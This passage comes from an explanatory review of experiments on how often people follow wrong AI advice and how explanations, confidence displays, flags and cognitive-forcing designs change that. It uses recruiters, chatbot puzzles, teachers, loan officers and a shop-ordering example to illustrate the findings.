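Nearly three quarters of the recruiters agreed that they had considerable experience in recruitment. The 75% AI raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points compared with similar recruiters who had no AI, but raised it by only 0.4 points among less experienced recruiters. The near-perfect AI raised the share by 10.9 points among experienced recruiters and by 16.8 points among the less experienced, who were more willing to follow its recommendations.

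With the 75% AI, the less experienced recruiters spent about 9 seconds longer per application, nearly as much extra time as the experienced ones (11 seconds), but with almost no benefit. These subgroups are small, and the paper does not test whether the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if checking only helps people who know what to look for. A company that gives inexpert staff a worse tool to keep them alert may pay for longer checks and still get the worse tool's mistakes.

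Dell'Acqua also writes that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it and improved. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) repeats this and attributes the improvement to their learning the AI's weaknesses. These recruiters did become more accurate between the first and second halves of the main task, but recruiters with no AI improved by about as much. The advantage from the 75% AI was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. The extra time they took did fall, from 12 seconds to 8, so they may have become more efficient.

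### Collins's objections

In the study, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The study became well known through accounts that overstate its results. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with lower-quality AI "or no AI at all".

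Collins's main objection is that the study addresses the wrong question. Recruiters got about 72% of decisions right alone, 75% with the AI that was 75% accurate and 74% with the one that was 85% accurate. If they had followed the 85% AI every time, they would have got 85% right, well above all three groups and level with the recruiters who had the near-perfect AI. On this view, the recruiters with the 85% AI relied on it too little. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, and notes that research on statistical prediction has often found that people with a good algorithm do worse than the algorithm alone.

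This is persuasive for the task Dell'Acqua set, but that task left recruiters little to contribute. They saw a limited set of facts about each candidate, had to judge them only on mathematics, and could not phone a referee. A store manager who knows about the event next door has information the AI lacks, and removing the manager would lose it. The calculation still counts against deliberately choosing the 75% AI. A firm that has the 85% AI and wants accuracy on such a task should let it decide.

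Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy caused the result. The instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Recruiters may have reacted to these words rather than to the percentages, which Collins suspects had no effect. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. The eight practice applications would have done little to correct a false impression, since the better AI would be right on about seven of them and the weaker one on six.

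Lastly, Collins notes that the study combines a weak treatment with a p-value close to 0.05, a pattern that often goes with findings that later fail to replicate. Dell'Acqua registered the hypotheses and both measures of accuracy in advance, which normally gives some protection, but Collins could not check the registration because it was under embargo. Collins expects the accuracy difference to disappear in a replication and is more optimistic about the time difference. That seems about right, because the evidence on time is much stronger.

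### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study, which is still a working paper. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua's later article in the journal *Organization Science*, lists it as one, and so did the HBS AI Institute when it looked back on the study in 2026.

The closest thing to a second test is *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). It recruited members of the American public online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, with an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, was right 73.3% of the time. Participants could look things up and earned more for accurate answers. Like many business users, they had no training in the task.

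This experiment supports the model's central mechanism more directly than the recruiters' results do. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. In a second experiment, with new participants, each person judged some statements with the AI's estimates and others without them. With the estimates, participants were somewhat less likely to click through to a search, but they judged 72.3% of statements correctly, against 68.9% without. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort made participants' own judgement only slightly less accurate, mostly on statements the AI rated as likely to be false.

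The larger problem was that participants were overconfident. When the AI's confidence was fairly high, they did worse than they would have by following it, mainly because they gave too much weight to what they thought they knew. They beat the AI only when its confidence was low. The best arrangement used the AI's decision in high-confidence cases and left the rest to people, which raised accuracy to 74.9%.

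The researchers then projected results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. If people made every decision, joint accuracy would still rise from 74.1% to 83.0%, but the AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people decided only the cases where they were likely to beat the AI, about one in seven, overall accuracy would be 86.7%.

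## How often people follow wrong advice in controlled experiments

The people who judged Wikipedia statements did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI on its own. Pooled results from hundreds of experiments are similar. The largest collection is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. In late October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis*. On average they find augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, but not synergy, where the two together do better than either alone.

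### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

The experiments measured performance in many different ways, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

g = (average with AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average.

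People with AI scored higher than people working alone (g = 0.53). If managers' ordering scores in a shop had a standard deviation of 10 points, this would be a gain of 5.3 points, enough to put about 70% of managers with AI above the average manager without it. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI scored lower than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35, or 3.5 points in the shop example). The two figures come from different sets of experiments, so adding them does not give the AI's lead over people.

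Much of the shortfall probably comes from people relying on the AI too little, as the recruiters with the 85% AI did, rather than from automation bias. The AI outperformed people on average in decision tasks. When the AI alone is better than people alone at a yes-or-no decision, a shortfall means that people overrode more good advice than bad.

The same pattern appears in studies of older AI. In 2024 the same three researchers published a conventional meta-analysis of 370 results, mostly from non-generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Those results hardly overlap with the newer collection. The shortfall looks larger in the newer collection, but its margin of error runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the earlier figure, so the shortfall may not have grown.

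People gained more from AI when the AI alone was better than they were, and when the two divided the work into separate subtasks. Dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Gains were larger when the AI explained its answers, and smaller among crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks). Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. They examined many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

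The averages are a poor forecast for any particular shop, because about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The review counts speed and creative quality as performance alongside accuracy, and it covers only generative AI, so the Chinese chain's ordering software would not have qualified. Small experiments also reported larger gains over people alone than big ones did, which can happen when small studies with unremarkable results go unpublished. Leaving out unusual experiments lowers the gain only to 0.45 but shrinks the shortfall to −0.20.

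AI agents went through 15,495 records to arrive at the 420 papers. To test whether the agents could be trusted, the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an AI model from a different company rechecked a further 30. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but even with no such errors in a sample of 30, up to about 10% of papers could still contain them.

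### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Researchers need an AI whose mistakes they control to measure directly how often people follow wrong advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 participants in total. The participants worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a boxed lunch and a drink cost 22 yuan together, and the lunch costs 20 yuan more than the drink. Many people say the drink costs 2 yuan, but it costs 1 yuan.

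In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory. A third of them worked on puzzles alone, and the others could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, at random, with a short rationale. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

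| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, whether or not people consulted it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Followed the chatbot after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong (the paper's abstract rounds this to 15). People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65% on average), and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

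The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of its influence. People consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If its presence made no difference to people who didn't consult it, the whole 14.3-point fall came from those who did, whose accuracy therefore fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So out of 100 people who asked and got a wrong answer, about 80 followed it, but only about 27 would otherwise have been right.

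Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. However, their data record people's answers but not their reasoning, so someone who read the chatbot's rationale closely and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it.

### Pay and feedback

The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback could help people resist wrong advice. It gave some of its 450 online participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, this raised the rejection of its wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, with the rate rising from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they were not simply becoming more suspicious.

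That sounds like a success, but the picture changes when we compare it with how people did on a puzzle without the chatbot:

| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points among people without the bonus and feedback, and by about 19 points among people with them. The second group tried harder and got more puzzles right on their own, so their accuracy had further to fall. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was available, this group got 63.3% right, about the same as without it. These comparisons are imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, the bonus and feedback seem to have improved people's own reasoning without making wrong advice less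 harmful.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters to a company because money is much easier to provide than feedback. A store manager, for example, finds out days later how the boxed lunches sold, and never finds out how a different order would have sold.

### From puzzles to shops

Steven Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). He and Nave plan field studies in settings such as medicine, law and education.

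The puzzles probably overstate how often managers would follow wrong advice in some ways and understate it in others. The chatbot's mistakes were especially hard to notice because they matched the participants' own first guesses. A manager would more easily notice a forecasting tool ordering 240 boxed lunches instead of 24, because the number looks wrong. A manager may also have private information, such as an event next door, while the participants had only the puzzle. On the other hand, a manager has less reason to think hard, because doing so can't make them certain of tomorrow's demand for lunches, whereas anyone who thinks hard enough about the puzzle can find the answer and be certain of it.

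Few businesses would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the first experiment, they would get about 67% of the puzzles right (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5), well above the 46% they managed alone. On the same assumption, access to the chatbot would raise accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) notes that deferring can be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate.

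If Dell'Acqua's model is right, people would check a better chatbot less, and the share of its wrong answers they follow could rise above 80%. It would also give far fewer wrong answers, so the total number of errors could still fall. To know its own risk, a company therefore needs to know how often its tool is wrong and how often staff catch the mistakes. The experiment can give only a rough estimate of how often staff catch them.

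### A wrong grade on the screen

Unlike a chatbot, much business software shows its recommendation without being asked, and a Greek experiment with teachers comes closer to this. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The work consisted of five answers, with a list showing whether each was correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI, and each teacher then gave their own grade.

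When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and about 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. The paper reports that the AI label made the error 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers; the plain averages give about 14%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

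The wrong advice influenced teachers whoever they thought had given it, and the AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points to their error. The harsh grade was 3 points too low, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still gave final grades nearly 1.5 points from the fair one, even though they could see the number of correct answers.

It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI grade stand because they saw the AI as more competent than a colleague. But teachers in the same study rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the grade was harsh or generous. They also gave these ratings after grading, so some teachers may have been justifying what they had just done.

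The teachers responded to a written scenario, and no student's grade depended on their answers. Shaw objects to such designs in general, because showing people a supposed AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult a live AI. That is a good objection to studies of how people use chatbots, but it applies less to a loan officer whose screen shows a credit score on every application. If loan officers respond as the teachers did, the applicants harmed would be those the software rates too low, and the bank might never notice, because it doesn't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

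### When correcting the tool takes work

People can also leave an error uncorrected after noticing it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the data-labelling experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, with 2,784 American participants. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

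In Dell'Acqua's model, people spend effort finding out whether the tool is wrong. Here, some of the effort comes afterwards, in reporting the mistake, and people can avoid it by pretending they didn't notice. A company that counts uncorrected errors will therefore overestimate how many its staff failed to notice. This is another reason to keep override forms short, since a long one may lead a store manager to let through errors that he or she has spotted.

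Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus too, and still followed a lot of wrong advice. Together with Shaw and Nave's third experiment, these results suggest that feedback may have done more than money to make people reject wrong answers, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

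### Who follows wrong advice

In the emissions experiment, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues had asked about these attitudes a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, so the task can't have shaped the answers. Shaw and Nave asked about trust only after the puzzles, but found a similar pattern. In their first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

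Wharton Executive Education concludes that a company runs the highest risk if its keenest AI users are also the ones who rarely challenge the answers they get. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that a company needs sceptics. Both experiments included planted errors, and distrust works well with a chatbot that is wrong half the time. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, a sceptic would have many more chances to reject good advice than bad.

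People's stated attitudes to AI are an imperfect guide to how they respond to its advice. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, yet they deferred more to a harsh grade when it carried an AI label. The effect looked stronger among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but these differences are uncertain, and Goulas and colleagues advise interpreting them cautiously.

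Expertise seems to help, though the groups compared usually differ in other ways too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age, from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as performance in practice rounds.

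The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to the quality of the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described its source as thoroughly tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. This suggests that telling staff how reliable a tool is may help, at least if they know enough to use that information.

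But the cadets differed from the public in several ways, any of which might explain part of the gap. They were better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% right in practice against 52%, and they knew more about AI. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of trials. This figure is hard to use. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it includes rounds where the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as rejecting the advice.

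There is better evidence that trained people can give AI advice too little weight. In a separate experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists did this, and that AI predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgement as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. A store manager can make that mistake too. If the manager's and the software's forecasts are both high because last Friday was busy, the agreement adds little to either forecast alone.

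Experts are better able to spot wrong recommendations but may overrule right ones too readily. For novices, the larger danger is probably failing to spot a wrong one.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less, and suggest that the effect varies with the task. It is therefore unclear whether a manager rushing to order hundreds of lines before the delivery cut-off would accept more of them unread.

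Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure in their second experiment by giving 228 of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share who followed its wrong answers was about the same with time pressure (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The share who followed its correct answers fell from 80.3% to 67.4% under time pressure, though the difference between these two changes could be due to chance. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain some of the drop.

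Time pressure clearly made people worse at the puzzles. Among people working without the chatbot, it reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. In the analysis that combines all three experiments, people under time pressure who received a wrong answer found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the time limit. In another 13.8% of cases, they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. A hurried manager may therefore override the tool as often as usual but benefit much less from doing so, and a company that monitored only the override rate would not notice the difference.

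### A trial with managers

Unlike the experiments above, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) gave managers misleading AI advice on business decisions. This registered online trial from the University of Stavanger in Norway was designed for people with at least a year's experience of leading others. It tests whether good advice makes them more willing to accept bad advice later.

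Participants work through three cases. In the first, they value a warehouse after hearing that the seller wants about $5.2 million, although comparable sales put its value at $4.44 million. In the second, they estimate the chance that a job candidate who passed a test is exceptional. The test is 95% accurate, but only 1% of candidates are exceptional, so the answer is about 16%. One group gets sound AI advice on these two cases after giving a first answer, and the other gets none.

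Everyone then gets bad advice on the third case. A company has spent $90 million on an AI product that a competitor has already beaten on quality and price, and a full launch would cost another $10 million and probably lose money. The AI recommends launching to protect the company's investment. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people base their next decision on money they cannot recover. The advice has the same layout as the earlier sound advice, including a warning about bias, and it calls stopping the project the biased choice. A manager who has learned to trust the format may not notice that the reasoning is wrong.

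Data collection is complete, but the trial's registry entry listed no results when Rønning last updated it on 6 November 2026. Recruitment was slow, and only 102 eligible leaders took part instead of the planned 200, with 53 in the group that got advice throughout and 49 in the other. If about half of the leaders accept the bad advice, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 28 percentage points between the groups, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

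## What changes to the interface do: experiments on explanations, prompts and warnings

In Rønning's trial, both the good and the bad advice come with reasons and a warning about bias. Designers add features like these to help people catch a tool's mistakes. But in experiments, some features make people follow the tool more often without improving their decisions, and an explanation that misleads people in one task can help them in another.

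### Reasons in prose

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for start-ups with social aims. Its staff reject about half of the entries before outside judges see the rest. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a health competition. Only 72 of them were staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates, although Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, calls them all experienced evaluators.

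Screeners passed or rejected each entry on five criteria while a timer counted down from 2.5 minutes. MIT Solve regards three criteria as objective: whether the start-up has at least a prototype, whether the entry addresses the challenge and whether it uses technology. The other two are matters of judgement. One is whether the entry is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4, or the same verdicts with a written rationale for each criterion.

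| Share of screeners who rejected the entry | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 recommended passing it | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting it on an objective criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting it on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a difference only in the last row, where it added 12 percentage points to the effect of the verdict alone (p = 0.006). Experts were as susceptible as students.

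These extra rejections do not seem to have improved the selection. In the April 2025 version of the paper, screeners with bare verdicts chose better entries, as rated by outside judges, than screeners with rationales or with no AI. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups did better than people alone. The 2026 revision, which Wright quotes, reports an improvement only with bare verdicts. The versions differ on whether AI with a rationale beats no AI, but none of them shows a rationale beating a bare verdict. According to Wright, rationales also led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and to make fewer "productive overrides", where a person correctly overrules bad advice.

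The rationales did not change how long screeners took, but they may have changed how screeners spent that time. Each rationale was about 200 words long, which takes 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That is a third of the time on the timer, so a screener who read one had that much less time for the application. Without a timer, screeners might have read both the rationale and the application, so the harm could be smaller in a less hurried workplace.

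*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found in an experiment that AI-written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change accuracy, however persuasive the text was.

### Reasons as a list of factors

Many business tools list the factors that pushed a prediction up or down instead of giving reasons in prose. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of explanation on 200 people from Prolific. Participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's answer. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

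Across both groups, the average participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once over the twelve cars, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The AI therefore made people slightly less accurate. Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations contribute to this by making the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and those who did so adopted more of its wrong answers.

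The evidence for that chain is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the feelings of transparency, trust or responsibility, which participants reported after the task. In the direct comparison between the groups, seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with adopting wrong answers. This is about 0.3 extra mistakes per person over the twelve cars, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no sign that explanations helped, but it doesn't establish that they did harm.

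### Explanations that people avoid

Software often puts its reasons behind a button marked "Why?", so users see them only if they choose to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part online. They reviewed pairs of $10,000 loan requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. About 80% of participants chose to see these risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when one was available (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*).

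Participants who earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid were more likely than others to look at the predictions. They were less likely to look at the explanations, especially after learning that the explanations could involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so they probably weren't skipping explanations to avoid extra reading.

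Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money, even though they had a financial reason to accept it. Such overrides may not help borrowers. In an experiment described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. These overrides were no more accurate, and De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, says the explanations did not make decisions fairer either.

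A store manager ordering lunches has no such conflict of conscience. But more than half of Chan's participants declined an explanation, and a busy manager with hundreds of order lines would probably open an even smaller share of the explanations offered.

### Whether the reader can check the explanation

In *AutoAnalysis*, however, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Research by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), includes both outcomes. One experiment used visual puzzles in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern, and another used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants, most of whom had a scientific or technical background, saw an AI's answer with various kinds of support.

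| Share of the AI's mistakes that people caught | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with an AI-written explanation | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer with the AI's probability of being right | 37.5% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people with AI-written explanations got 72.5% right, while the AI itself got 60%. They were the only group to beat the AI. On the puzzles, explanations seemed to make people worse at catching mistakes, though the differences between the types of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). With only about 20 people in each group, a larger study could produce quite different figures.

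The reversal probably occurred because people could check one kind of explanation but not the other. If the AI objects that an argument confuses correlation with causation, the reader can check the passage. An explanation of a visual pattern puts shapes into words, and the reader must turn them back into shapes, which may take as much work as solving the puzzle. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study with doctors and laypeople that also used images and also found that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

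Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the role of effort more directly, in five studies with 731 people who worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the maze, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos uses the same reasoning to explain why people accepted the AI's answer in an earlier reading comprehension experiment, where checking its summary and explanation was as hard as doing the exercise.

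Dell'Acqua's model gives an idea of how far easier checks could reduce errors. In the example with the 75% AI, a checking effort of 0.2 led to errors in 4% of decisions. If an explanation halves the effort to 0.1, the recruiter checks everyone who scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and the error rate falls to 1% (0.1²). An explanation that merely sounds convincing makes the recruiter more certain of the AI without making checks easier, so the recruiter checks less.

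The MIT Solve results fit this account reasonably well. Rationales did no extra harm on objective criteria, such as whether there is a prototype, which screeners can check in the application. Screeners who clicked around more were also more likely to overrule a rejection on objective criteria that came with a rationale, but they chose how much to click, so the clicking may not have been the cause. Rationales did sway screeners on questions that the application can't settle, such as whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time.

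Checkability does not explain everything. At MIT Solve, rationales about objective criteria did no harm, but they were no better than verdicts alone. Explanations written by human experts raised accuracy on the logic questions only to 55.5%, even though people could check those against the passage too. The puzzles and the logic questions also differed in other ways, including the AI model and the style of explanation. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommend withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas. That seems right for matters of judgement, but a tool that rejects an entry for lacking a prototype should probably point to the relevant page.

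Sometimes users can check an explanation against something they already know. In another of Chan's experiments, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then found out, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because it would now show them whether the AI had wrongly penalised the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through this reasoning.

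A store manager could make the same mistake. Suppose the software recommends a small order because few lunches sold last Friday, and the manager knows that roadworks blocked the entrance that day. The manager needs both facts to see that the recommendation is too low, but may not think to look for the software's reason because he or she already feels well informed.

### Showing how sure the tool is

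A probability takes about a second to read, which makes it far cheaper than a rationale. It also had the best record for catching mistakes in the visual puzzles. But people who saw it followed only 75.8% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 84.2% among people who saw an explanation. (That difference could be due to chance as well.) Which display leads to better decisions therefore depends on how often the tool is right. If p is the tool's accuracy and people's behaviour stays the same:

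accuracy with an explanation = 0.842p + 0.162(1 − p)

accuracy with a probability = 0.758p + 0.375(1 − p)

The two displays give equal results when p is about 0.72. With a less accurate tool, showing the probability works better. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, people would get 77% right with the explanation and 72% with the probability. The samples are too small to justify choosing a display based on these numbers, but the calculation shows why a company should count how often staff reject good advice as well as how many of the tool's mistakes they catch.

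Showing the probability did not improve accuracy on the logic questions. People who saw it got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer.

A displayed probability helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers marked "70%" are right. The probabilities in the visual puzzles were raw, uncalibrated outputs. Percentages from a chatbot can be worse. In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4 scored every criterion after writing its reasoning, and the same entry could receive a different score on another run. Lane and colleagues warn that these scores are not true probabilities. A shop's forecasting tool is easier to calibrate, because the shop can compare past forecasts with actual sales.

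A calibrated figure may be most useful for deciding which cases a person should look at. Agarwal and colleagues got their best results on the Wikipedia statements by leaving only the low-confidence cases to people. Cohen and colleagues considered a similar division for the puzzles, but they worked it out from existing data and didn't test it on new participants.

### Flagging a decision or recommending one

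A tool can also draw attention to a decision without suggesting an answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that compared the two approaches in chess, where software is extremely accurate and researchers can measure the quality of every move. The roughly 300 players came from 55 countries and ranged from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with official master titles. They played full games. In some, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments, in others it only flagged those moments as important, and in the rest players had no help.

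Players who were given a recommended move did best on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the recommendations without calculating. Flags helped less at the critical moment, but players who received them slowed down, thought harder and played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

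Most of the other experiments could not have detected these later mistakes, because they measured each decision separately. But chess may exaggerate the effect, because a recommended move can leave a player in a position they did not plan for, and they have to choose the next move from there. Today's lunch order has a much weaker effect on tomorrow's. The closest equivalent in a shop is probably a manager who has accepted recommendations for months and then has to order alone when the system fails.

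Flags gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, but less experienced players gained less from them and often needed more explicit help. Knowing that a decision is important is not much use to someone who doesn't know what to do about it. An experienced manager who sees "unusual demand likely on Friday" can work out a number, but a new manager probably needs to be given the number as well.

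Software can also fail to flag a problem, a weakness that the chess experiment did not test. The chess software was so accurate that players could safely assume it had flagged the right moments. A shop manager who looks only at flagged lines can miss problems in the others.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Interfaces can also delay the recommendation until the person has thought about the problem, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Examples include requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's, or to consider why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) applied it to AI advice. It argued that people mostly decide by mental shortcuts, which would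 explain why adding explanations alone had not stopped them from following bad advice.

In early experiments on one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog*. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. This hardly matters in an hour-long experiment, but staff who face the same step every morning may start typing any number to get past it.

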